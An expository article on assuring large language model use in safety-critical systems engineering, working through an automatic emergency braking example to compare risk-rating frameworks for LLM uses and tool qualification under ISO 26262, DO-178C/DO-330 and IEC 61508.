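# Standard assurance for large language models in systems engineering: what carries over from reliability, traceability and assurance cases

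## How engineers assure critical systems, and where language models enter

Systems engineering is the discipline of building large technical systems whose parts have to work together. Engineers write down requirements for the whole system, divide it into components, build them, and check the assembled system against those requirements. For cars, aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill, they must also convince people outside the project, often a regulator, that the system is safe enough to use. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text or code from a written prompt, now have uses at every stage of this work. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) list uses that include deriving requirements from regulations, writing test cases and gathering the evidence for a product's release. They also find that many companies lack common standards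 for checking LLM output.

Automatic emergency braking is a manageable example of the problem. The function monitors the road with cameras or radar and brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) describes a version from the Technical University of Munich in which LLMs drafted design models, test scenarios and part of the code. SDVs are software-defined vehicles, cars whose functions depend mostly on software. The team demonstrated the function according to Regulation 152, the braking rule for cars and vans published by UNECE, a United Nations commission.

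### One requirement, down and up the V

The American rule for the same function, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a new car to brake by itself when it is about to hit a vehicle ahead, at any forward speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 the US road-safety agency NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to 2031, citing tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

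Engineers often draw a project as a V, which they call the V-model. The left arm runs downward from the requirements for the whole vehicle, through the design, to the code of each component. The right arm runs upward from tests of single components to tests of the finished vehicle. Each level of testing checks the level of specification across from it.

On the way down, engineers break the requirement into smaller ones. Petrovic and Knoll's function is a chain of four software components, which detect objects, calculate the time to collision, decide whether to brake, and control the vehicle. LLMs wrote the second and third. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, and the braking decision needs a threshold for it. A car that approaches a stopped vehicle at speed v and slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the threshold must be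 at least v/2a. At 80 km/h, if hard braking on a dry road gives 8 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop and the minimum threshold is 1.4 seconds, before any allowance for delay in the brakes. At 30 km/h the minimum is about half a second. A single threshold for all speeds would make the car brake too early in town or too late on a main road, so the specification for the braking decision has to make the threshold depend on speed.

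The code sits at the bottom of the V, and testing starts there. One component test might give the calculation a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s and check that it returns 2 seconds. Another might use a closing speed of zero to check that the code doesn't divide by zero. Next, engineers run the components together. Petrovic and Knoll did so in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where the assembled function braked before a stationary obstacle. At the top of the V, engineers test the whole car on a track. In the American procedure, the car approaches a stopped dummy vehicle at a speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the driver braking, and it passes if it stops without contact. The run begins five seconds away from the dummy, which at 80 km/h is 111 metres.

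In this V, the tests do not cover the full requirement. The requirement extends to 145 km/h, but the no-contact tests end at 80 km/h, or at 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. Engineers therefore need other evidence that the function works on a fast motorway. They must also keep the function from braking too readily, even though that would help it in the tests with the dummy vehicle. Another clause requires that when the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, the function must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

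### Assurance and its terms

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence others can inspect, that a system or process has the properties claimed for it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, argues that all safety certification rests on an argument from evidence to claims, whatever form the paperwork takes. The evidence includes facts about the product, such as the results of the track test, and about the process, such as the developers' qualifications or a record that they followed the coding rules.

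An integrity level is a grade, based on the harm a failure could do, that sets how rigorous development and checking must be. DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Car engineers following ISO 26262 set the grade by asking how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control it. The answers can differ between failures of the same function. If emergency braking fails to act, an alert driver can still brake, but a driver can do little about a sudden full stop in a motorway lane, so unwanted braking may deserve the stricter grade.

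Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that meet it, and back. An engineer should be able to follow the links from the 145 km/h limit to the threshold in the braking decision and the tests that exercise it, and from any line of code back to a requirement. A line with no link to a requirement may do something nobody asked for. At level A, aircraft engineers look for such code by writing tests from the requirements and then measuring which branches of the program the tests reach. If a regulator later changes the speed range, engineers can also use the links to find which artefacts (requirements, models, source files, tests and other products of engineering work) they have to revisit.

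An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case, and they often draw it as a diagram. For the braking function, one claim might be that the car stops for a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h on a dry road. The track runs are the evidence, and the argument has to show why a limited number of runs is enough to support the claim at the speeds in between. When engineers certify a system to a standard, most of that argument is left unwritten, because the committee behind the standard had it in mind when choosing what evidence to require. Rushby thinks an explicit case can fit an unusual system better than a general standard does. But he also cites the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found that its safety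 case was worthless.

### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from wear or chance in hardware, such as a corroded radar connector, while systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or code. A second radar is a good defence against corrosion in the first. But if the braking threshold is wrong above 110 km/h, every car with that software will brake too late in the same circumstances, and a second computer running the same code will have the same fault.

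IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, classes every software failure as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that probability still has a place in software safety. Software that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, but chance governs when that input occurs during operation, so it makes sense to speak of a failure rate.

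Classical standards control software mistakes mainly through a rigorous process rather than a measured failure rate. Aviation rules set a tolerable failure rate for each degree of harm, but the extra objectives at the higher software levels all concern correctness, meaning agreement between the code and its requirements. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since the guideline does not explain how more evidence of correctness produces fewer failures. The prescribed tests do not measure the failure rate either. Rushby points out in *High-Assurance SW* that they check small units of code for correctness, whereas estimating reliability would need a great many random tests that reproduce the conditions of actual use.

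The approach still has a good record. When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Rushby gives part of the credit for the record to circumstances outside the standards, including experienced companies, thorough accident investigation and aircraft generations that arrive 10 or 20 years apart. The slow pace gives committees time to learn. LLM developers replace their models within months, so a process standard for LLMs would have to work without that advantage.

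LLMs also combine the two kinds of failure in an unfamiliar way. An LLM's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different code on a second attempt. But once engineers install a version of that code in the car, any mistake in it is systematic.

### Three roles for a language model

In *Transforming Software Engineering and Software Acquisition with Large Language Models*, Robert, Ozkaya and Schmidt distinguish AI inside a finished system from AI that helps people build the system. For safety work, it helps to distinguish a third role, in which the LLM writes or reviews the evidence that the system is safe. An error in any of these roles can lead to a failure of the braking function.

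In Munich, engineers used the LLM mostly as a tool to produce artefacts, and the resulting car runs ordinary code. Petrovic, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn in *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* that LLMs reading Regulation 152 often miss critical numbers and fail to distinguish test conditions, such as laden and unladen vehicles. If an LLM specifies an empty car where the regulation calls for a loaded one, the test runs and passes, but the loaded car goes untested.

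Small changes in the input can also greatly affect an LLM's output. In an experiment by Petrovic and Knoll, GPT-4o turned written requirements into settings for the simulator. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 80% of its first attempts at describing the vehicle and its sensors were entirely correct. This fell to 10% when the researchers shuffled the order of related sensor requirements. GPT-4o got no pedestrian scenarios fully right, even with ten attempts, because the paths of the car and the pedestrian have to meet at the right moment. Conventional software can catch some errors of this sort. When the team asked several LLMs for design models in the file format its checking tools needed, at most 20% of the files were valid. All were valid when the LLMs wrote a simpler format and a compiler produced the final file. Valid files could still have incorrect content, and GPT-4o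 scored about 93% for correct content.

An LLM can also be a component of the finished product. Suppose a carmaker replaced the object detector with an LLM that reads camera images and reports what is on the road. *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* (Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues, 2024) describes such components as non-deterministic, hard to interpret and prone to making things up. The LLM might mistake the shadow of an overpass for a stopped vehicle, and the car would brake hard in moving traffic. Conventional systems already make this mistake. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-trade article on the postponed deadline, truckers blame overpass shadows and roadside guardrails for false activations. The article also describes a federal investigation, still open, that began with 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in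 their lane.

An LLM that writes safety evidence may do damage that is harder to notice. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) tried ChatGPT on a hazard analysis of emergency braking. In the simplest arrangement, the experts gave the model only the names of the system and the method and let it do the rest, which amounts to trusting it completely. Petrovic and Knoll give the LLM a narrower job. It turns written safety guidelines into formal rules, such as a 100-millisecond limit on how long an event may take, and an ordinary program checks the design against them. If the LLM wrote 1,000 instead of 100, the program would work correctly and still approve a braking decision that came 900 milliseconds late. At 80 km/h the car covers 20 metres in that time. If the same LLM had also drafted the design, it might have misread the guideline the same way both times, and the program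 would find no conflict between the design and the rule.

### One-off reviews and the proposals to replace them

Many companies decide whether to allow such uses through an LLM risk review, a one-off judgement by a team or company with no shared scale or required evidence. For the braking project, a software lead and a safety engineer might meet to watch a demonstration, agree that somebody will read the output, and approve the tool. This review is quick and involves people who know the product, and it is probably enough for drafting meeting notes.

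It works poorly once a model's output can reach the brakes. Without a shared scale, the test team may call its use of an LLM low-risk because a person reads every scenario, while the control team calls a similar use high-risk because the code ends up in the car. A safety manager then has no way to compare the two ratings. Otten and colleagues warn that without company-wide standards for prompts, model validation and data, practice becomes inconsistent between departments. No one has to produce evidence either, so approval can rest on a few successful prompts, which may be weak evidence, as the shuffled sensor list in Munich shows.

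The review also doesn't have to be repeated when the model changes. In July 2025 the Munich group used GPT-4o to generate test scenarios and vehicle code; by October 2026 it was reporting safety-analysis results for GPT-5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. An approval based on one of these models is little evidence that the next one is suitable. Engineers who change a brake component normally repeat the tests that depend on it, but a one-off review doesn't require them to recheck the LLM that helped to write the component.

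There are five competing views on what should replace these reviews. Otten and colleagues propose rating each use by the LLM's autonomy and the impact of a wrong output, and matching the controls to the rating. Others would treat the LLM like any other engineering tool and require tool qualification, which is evidence that people can trust it for a stated use without fully rechecking its output. Advocates of assurance cases want a written argument, open to challenge, for every serious use. Those who take a stricter position accept LLM output only after independent verification, meaning a check by a person, team or tool that did not produce the artefact and does not share the producer's sources of error. The most cautious don't want engineers to rely on an LLM until someone has shown that it improves the work.

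Four questions are in dispute. Can anyone measure an LLM's reliability well enough for critical work, where reliability is the probability that it completes a stated number of tasks in a stated environment without failure? What must traceability records include when an LLM wrote the artefact? Do human reviewers catch the errors that LLMs make? Who should write the standard, and who should check that a company meets it?

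## First view: rate each use by autonomy and impact

A company that wants to replace one-off reviews could start with a shared rating scale. Otten and colleagues at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe published one, the LLM Risk Assessment Framework, in February 2026. A team rates each use of an LLM twice, once for how independently the LLM works and once for how much damage a wrong output could do. The two ratings together put the use in one of four risk classes. Each class has its own controls, ranging from a plausibility check to extensive validation.

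### Levels, classes and controls

The autonomy scale draws on the SAE levels of driving automation, in which responsibility gradually shifts from the driver to the car. At level 0 (assisted), the LLM improves material the engineer has supplied without going beyond it. At level 1 (guided), it also proposes its own ideas, such as a different parameter setting, but an engineer must approve each one before it takes effect. At level 2 (supervised), it does a whole task, such as writing a set of requirements, while a person monitors the work and intervenes if something looks wrong. At level 3 (fully automated), people use the output without checking it.

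The biggest change comes between levels 1 and 2. Nothing happens at level 1 without approval, so a distracted engineer holds up the work, but at level 2 a distracted engineer lets mistakes through.

The impact scale has three levels. Impact is low if a wrong output has minimal or reversible consequences. It is medium if the output affects the system only indirectly, so that a mistake can spread into later steps. It is high if the LLM directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or handles sensitive data or data that matters for legal compliance.

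Risk rises diagonally across the grid of twelve combinations, from low-impact assisted work to high-impact, fully automated work. Otten and colleagues describe the four classes as follows.

| Risk class | Typical combination | Controls | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low autonomy and low impact | Normal quality management, with a person checking that outputs are plausible | Help with documentation, looking things up |
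| Low | Moderate autonomy or limited impact | Continuous monitoring and, preferably, explanations of the output | Summaries, consistency checks on requirements, design review assistants |
| Medium | Medium to high autonomy and moderate to high impact | Validation before deployment, a person who confirms that artefacts are correct and traceable, explanations of the reasoning | Generating requirements, design proposals or test cases |
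| High | High autonomy in critical or safety-relevant work | Comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms, explanations, human oversight at all times, an assurance process similar to a safety case | Outputs that directly affect configurations, control logic or verification results |

### Five uses, rated

Otten and colleagues work through two examples. The first is a requirements checker, an LLM that examines individual requirements for completeness, consistency and clarity and suggests better wording. The user has to approve every change, so the autonomy level is "guided". A poor rewording could mislead engineers further down the V-model, so the impact is medium. Together, these ratings put the checker in the low-risk class.

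In the second example, people with little legal training describe a situation and the LLM decides whether a particular law applies to it. The users can't tell whether the answer is right, and Otten and colleagues rate the tool as fully automated. If the LLM overlooks a law that does apply, the company may break it and lose money or damage its reputation, so the impact is high and the tool is in the high-risk class. Otten and colleagues suggest that a legal expert may have to check the LLM's answers before anyone relies on them.

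In the braking project from the previous section, suppose an engineer pastes in notes from a day at the test track and asks the LLM to tidy them into an internal progress report. The LLM works only with the engineer's own notes, and the engineer was at the track and can correct mistakes. This is assisted work with low impact, and the risk is minimal.

Suppose the LLM prepares a full set of test scenarios from Regulation 152, as in Munich, and an engineer reviews them, so the work is supervised. A wrong scenario, such as one with an empty car instead of a loaded one, causes no harm by itself, but it may let a fault in the braking function through to a later stage. The impact is therefore medium. The risk is also medium, because test-case generation is a typical medium-risk use.

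The third use is writing the code for the braking decision. The impact is high because the code directly controls when the car brakes. If an AI agent adds the code to the vehicle software without review, the use is fully automated and clearly high-risk. If an engineer reviews the code first, the use fits both the high-risk class, which covers outputs that directly affect control logic, and the medium-risk class, which includes high-impact uses as long as human validation remains possible. A cautious safety manager would treat it as high-risk.

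### What a shared scale offers

The best argument for the framework is that people will probably use it. Rating the requirements checker takes two judgements and perhaps ten minutes. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, 2025) applies a more thorough method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts go through the actions that people and machines take to control a process and ask how each could lead to harm. The analysis identifies risks in how the tool behaves and in how engineers interact with it. It may well find hazards that no matrix would reveal, but a company with several hundred uses of LLMs is unlikely to analyse each one this way.

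A shared scale also makes ratings comparable. The framework requires the test team and the control team to rate autonomy and impact separately. If they still disagree, a safety manager can see whether the disagreement is about how much the reviewer does or what a mistake would cause.

The rating also belongs to the use rather than the model. Otten and colleagues argue that risk depends on where and how deeply a company integrates an LLM into its work. When a developer replaces a model after a few months, the test generator keeps its class, and the engineers know which controls to apply to the new version. They still have to repeat the validation, because the class doesn't depend on how well the new model performs the task. Somebody should also recheck the autonomy level from time to time, because engineers may begin to approve suggestions without reading them as the model improves. A use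 that the company rated as guided is then close to fully automated.

Otten and colleagues concede that further research has to validate the framework, and they present no evidence that teams using it let fewer mistakes through than teams with ordinary reviews. They also concede that it has no method for measuring the maturity of an LLM application, roughly how ready the application is for its task. This matters most in the upper classes. For example, the test generator needs validation before deployment, but a team that finds correct scenarios in 95% of trials can't tell from the framework whether that is enough.

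*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) addresses a similar gap at the level of the organisation. It proposes a "health check" based on five organisations that use generative AI in software, and distinguishes four ways they establish trust: operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. Such a check could help a carmaker judge its working practices, but the carmaker would still need a pass mark for the test generator.

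The controls for three of the four classes include explanations of the LLM's output or reasoning, yet Otten and colleagues list limited transparency among the main weaknesses of LLMs. An LLM asked to justify a braking threshold will give a reason that may sound convincing even if the threshold is wrong. An engineer would do better to recalculate the threshold from the speed and the deceleration.

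### Severity, controllability and exposure

Otten and colleagues relate their two scales to the factors that engineers use to rate hazards under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Impact corresponds to severity, and autonomy corresponds to controllability because it reflects how far a person can still step in and correct the LLM. The third factor, exposure, concerns how often the driving situation arises in ISO 26262. For LLMs, Otten and colleagues interpret it as how often and how widely people use the model.

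In the car standard, exposure counts as much as severity and controllability. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers can find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by adding the three scores. The highest sum, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, gives ASIL D, the strictest level. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums give no ASIL, and neither does any sum in which one of the scores is zero.

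A sudden full stop in a motorway lane may get the maximum score on all three factors. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking as examples of ASIL D. If the same failure could happen only in a rare situation with an exposure score of 2, the sum would be 8 and the level would drop to ASIL B.

The LLM framework names exposure but leaves it out of the matrix, so a team that runs an LLM ten times would get the same risk class and controls as a company that runs it in the same way ten thousand times. Suppose the LLM makes a serious mistake in one output out of 200 and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those mistakes. One output in 2,000 then contains an unnoticed serious mistake. The team has a 0.5% chance of ending up with at least one, while the company should expect about five.

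Numbers this large are realistic. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a manager at a national ministry reports that 94% of staff use generative AI every day, while the ministry is still writing its policies.

Otten and colleagues could reply that ratings under ISO 26262 don't depend on volume either. The standard's exposure score concerns the situations that a vehicle meets, so a carmaker assigns the same ASIL whether it sells a thousand cars or a million. A single bad output is also no worse because the LLM has produced many others. But the controls for LLMs rely heavily on people, and an engineer who can study ten test scenarios carefully can't give the same attention to ten thousand. Heavy use therefore weakens the human control that the autonomy rating assumes.

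Work on self-driving cars offers a possible remedy. Johansson and Sanfridson, two engineers in the Swedish vehicle industry, argue that the ISO 26262 method does not directly suit automated driving, partly because the number of relevant situations may be vast. They propose a quantitative risk norm, which sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence. A carmaker could do the same for LLMs and allow, for example, one unnoticed medium-impact mistake a year across all its teams. With the error rates above, ten runs a year would be well within the limit, but ten thousand would exceed it five times over, and the carmaker would have to improve the checks or use the LLM less. However, it would need to know the error rates to apply such a limit, and there is a separate dispute about whether anyone can measure them well enough.

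The comparison with controllability also has a weak point, because the two methods treat safeguards differently. Car engineers rate a hazard before they count the safeguards they plan to build in. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes how they evaluate the function without its internal safety mechanisms. The LLM framework, however, includes one safeguard, human review, in the autonomy rating. A team can therefore move its code generator from fully automated to supervised by promising that someone will review the code, and may get a lower risk class and lighter controls. If the reviewer rushes, the team keeps the lower class without the protection. It would be stricter to rate the use first as if nobody checked the output, and then decide how far review lowers the risk. That decision should depend on how often reviewers miss errors, which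 researchers have studied directly.

A person who is present may also be unable to help. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* reports that engineers generally assume the worst controllability score for self-driving cars at SAE level 3 or above, because the person in the driver's seat may be unable to take control. The lay users of the legal tool are in a similar position. Otten and colleagues rate the tool as fully automated because these users cannot judge its answers, even though they read every answer and decide what to do with it, as in guided use. A lawyer with the same tool might count as a supervisor. The autonomy level in this example therefore depends partly on whether anyone can recognize a mistake.

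### A third scale: can anyone see the mistake?

In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of LLMs in safety-critical engineering by impact, autonomy and, as a separate dimension, the observability of the artefact. They call this the IAO taxonomy. Observability here most naturally means how easily someone who examines the artefact can tell whether it is right. ISO 26262 applies a related idea to conventional tools, where the confidence a tool needs depends partly on how likely engineers are to notice its errors.

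Two uses in the braking project show how the third dimension could change a rating. In one, the LLM suggests clearer wording for a requirement. In the other, it goes through Regulation 152 and proposes a list of the clauses that apply to the braking function. In both, an engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Both uses are guided and have medium impact, so both are low-risk if rated like the requirements checker.

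But the engineer is much more likely to notice a mistake in a reworded requirement than in a list of clauses. A careful reader comparing the old and new wordings side by side can see that the LLM has changed "at least" to "more than". If the LLM leaves out the clause on loaded vehicles, every item on the list may still be correct, and the engineer can discover the gap only by reading the regulation, which is the work the LLM was supposed to save. With observability as a third scale, the clause finder would be rated at least medium risk, and the team would have to validate it before deployment. They could test it on a regulation whose relevant clauses engineers have already listed by hand, and count how many it misses.

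Observability could also justify a lighter rating. If an LLM converts a table of test results into another format and a simple program can confirm that every number is unchanged, heavy controls would waste the engineers' time. Thomas and Wagner treat unwarranted rejection of LLM tools as a risk, along with over-reliance on them. A company that rates harmless uses too high may also lead people to ignore the ratings.

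### Would two raters agree?

A shared scale is useful only if different people rate the same use similarly. Otten and colleagues report no trial in which several people rated the same uses, so the best available evidence comes from similar scales in other fields.

Experienced people often disagree when they apply a risk matrix. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* describes two studies at a large European airline. In one, ten accident investigators assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. In the other, software weighted the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and only four proved reliable enough to serve as experts. For cars, *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* notes that ISO 26262 provides no truly objective rating method and leaves the ASIL to specialists'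 judgement, which sometimes produces inconsistent results.

Part of the trouble is that the scales consist of ordered words. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions the border between two exposure examples in ISO 26262, "a few times per year" and "once a month or more often". The framework for LLMs has a similar border between indirect and direct influence on the system. A wrong test scenario doesn't change the car, so its influence seems indirect, but it directly changes a verification result, which is a mark of the high-risk class. Two engineers could therefore rate the Munich test generator differently without either misreading the definitions.

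The same critique applies to scales that combine different kinds of harm. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding the ways a product can fail, engineers rate annoyances, the loss of secondary or primary functions, and safety failures on one scale from 1 to 10. The LLM framework also has one impact scale for safety, reliability and compliance. Financial loss from a legal mistake and a fatal crash from faulty braking code both count as high impact. A safety manager with 40 high-risk uses would need another way to decide which to examine first.

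More precise instructions help to some extent. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors followed a written guide to score the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.58 or 0.73 (1 is perfect), depending on how heavily the statistic penalises larger differences. According to the paper, this is good enough for its purpose because a one-level difference changes the final results only slightly. In a matrix with four classes, a one-level difference can matter a great deal, because a team has to validate a medium-risk use before deployment but not a low-risk one.

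Some of the disagreement arose because projects sometimes described a control in their documentation, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, without setting up their software to enforce it. The same problem would affect LLM ratings. A carmaker's procedures might require an engineer to review every test scenario, while the tool lets unreviewed scenarios through. A rater who went by the procedure would choose "supervised", and one who looked at the tool would choose "fully automated".

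*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, reports much better agreement than the airline's. After practising on two examples, eight people from universities and industry answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of choosing its severity band, and the researchers calculated the band from their answers. The calculated band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. This figure includes matches that would have occurred by chance, and because one person set all the reference ratings, a mistake shared with that person would still count as agreement.

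*Towards increased reliability by objectification* takes a similar approach to car hazards. It breaks severity, exposure and controllability down into measurable parameters and derives the ASIL from them by rule. The rules for severity and controllability were tried out in a workshop with international safety experts. LLMs did poorly at assigning the ASIL in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark drawn from industrial hazard analysis. The best of 18 LLM set-ups, based on GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261. A short set of fixed rules scored 0.171, which was higher than five of the set-ups. These rules did better than most of the LLMs on severity and controllability but worse than all of them on exposure.

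Agreement inside one company would not make ratings comparable between companies, because other frameworks define autonomy differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that companies build for their own use, has five autonomy levels named after the user's role. At the highest, the user is an "observer" who can only monitor the agent. Otten and colleagues reserve their highest level for LLMs that work without human oversight. If a supplier's engineer watches an agent generate test scenarios but has no practical way to stop it, the supplier would choose the top level under ARC, while a carmaker using Otten and colleagues' scale might choose the second-highest.

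A company that adopts the LLM framework could reduce such disagreements by asking engineers factual questions and calculating the class from their answers. For the test generator, it might ask whether the software blocks unapproved scenarios, how many scenarios each reviewer handles in a day, and whether a reviewer could notice a missing scenario without going back to the regulation. Two engineers who disagree about the meaning of "supervised" could still give the same answers.

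## Second view: qualify the language model as an engineering tool

A risk rating helps a team decide how careful to be with an LLM, but not whether the team may rely on its output without rechecking it. Engineers already use tool qualification to answer that question for compilers and test tools. Supporters of the second view would put LLMs through the same procedure.

### Two ways a tool can do harm

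A compiler translates the source code of the braking function into instructions for the car's processor. If it mistranslates the comparison between the time to collision and the threshold, the car may brake late although the source code is correct. Nothing a test tool produces runs in the car, so it can't introduce an error there. But if it reports a pass when the code returned 3 seconds instead of 2, an existing error goes unnoticed. The ISO 26262 clause on tools, which LDRA quotes in *Beyond TÜV*, covers both dangers, since it concerns faulty tools that "can introduce or fail to detect errors".

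Engineers can either check the tool's output or qualify the tool. Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues (2021) write in *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* that the tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that the result holds only for a specific application. A carmaker that has qualified a compiler for the braking function, for example, can't assume that the result carries over to a project with different compiler settings. The supplier can help with a qualification kit, which may include the tool's requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports.

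### ISO 26262: tool impact and error detection

Part 8 of the car standard sets out the procedure. The team first specifies the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, along with the highest ASIL of the software the tool will help build (Bagnara, *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*).

Next, the engineers judge the tool's impact. TI1 means an error in the tool cannot introduce or hide a safety-related error, and TI2 means it can. For a TI2 tool, they also judge how confident they are that they would prevent or catch its errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. Together, these judgements determine the tool confidence level (TCL). Every TI1 tool gets TCL1, while a TI2 tool gets the TCL with the same number as its TD score. According to *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* in Semiconductor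 Engineering, TCL1 tools need no qualification, while the other two levels require work that may be complex and slow.

Suppose an LLM drafts test scenarios for the braking function from Regulation 152. If it omits a case, such as the loaded car, the tests can miss a fault, so the impact is TI2. If an engineer only skims the scenarios, the team can't be confident that anyone will notice the omission, so detection is TD3. Together, TI2 and TD3 give TCL3, so the team has to qualify the LLM.

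ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying a tool. The team can cite successful past use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or show that the supplier developed it to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool and software at ASIL C or D, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly.

The team can claim TD1 after a full manual review, in which an engineer compares every scenario with the regulation and then checks each clause of the regulation for missing scenarios. The LLM then drops to TCL1 and needs no qualification. A qualified checker can have the same effect, but only if it covers the errors that matter. A program that confirms that every speed and distance is in the permitted range would not detect the missing loaded car, but one that compares the scenarios with a complete table of the regulation's test conditions would, provided that engineers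 have checked the table.

In *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, Validas warns that TCL1 means the team must not trust the LLM and has to verify everything it produces, even though the rating may sound favorable. Validas, which sells qualification services, adds that this verification can cost more than qualifying the tool. If a careful check takes 15 minutes per scenario, checking 2,000 scenarios takes 500 hours, and the team has to repeat the work for each new set it generates.

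### DO-178C and DO-330: three criteria and five levels

Aviation has a similar starting point. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the rule: organisations that want to rely on a tool's output without full manual verification must qualify the tool under DO-330, the companion document to DO-178C. How much evidence they need depends on the level of the aircraft software and on three criteria:

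- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so that the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 applies if the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing other work.
- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could miss an error but the team doesn't use it to justify dropping other work.

LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out the resulting tool qualification levels (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

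| | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an aircraft maker uses an LLM to draft test cases for level A wheel-brake software and relies on them unchecked. The test cases aren't part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 doesn't apply. The LLM could fail to reveal an error, so it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the company also cuts back its code reviews because the tests look thorough, criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4. An LLM that wrote the braking code itself, with nobody verifying the result, would need TQL-1. Under ISO 26262, drafting tests and writing code have the same impact score, TI2.

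The LLM needs no qualification if engineers fully verify the test cases themselves, but if they leave that verification to a checker, they have to qualify the checker instead.

### IEC 61508: classes T1 to T3

The general standard for safety-related electronics sorts tools by what they contribute to the finished software. T1 tools, such as a text editor for notes, produce nothing that contributes to the executable code. T2 tools support testing or verification. They can miss a defect but can't create one in the code. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the code.

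An LLM that drafts test cases is a T2 tool, regardless of any later checks. The team must assess how heavily it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, and a review or a checker counts as a safeguard in that assessment. T2 and T3 tools must also have documentation that clearly defines their behaviour. For T3 tools, the team also needs evidence that they conform to that documentation.

The three schemes treat the same test-drafting LLM as follows.

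| Scheme | Engineers skim the output | A qualified checker covers all relevant errors | Engineers review the output in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL3, so the LLM needs qualification | TCL1 for the LLM | TCL1 for the LLM |
| DO-178C, level A | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team drops other work | No qualification of the LLM | No qualification of the LLM |
| IEC 61508 | T2, with heavy reliance on the LLM | T2, with the checker as a safeguard | T2, with the review as a safeguard |

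### The argument for treating an LLM as a tool

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applied this reasoning to AI in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. EASA (2026) writes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified, and more rigorously where the risk is greater. Full and independent verification is hard to achieve, because spot checks are not enough and a checker may not be independent if it shares the LLM's blind spots. The fourth view is mainly about this second problem.

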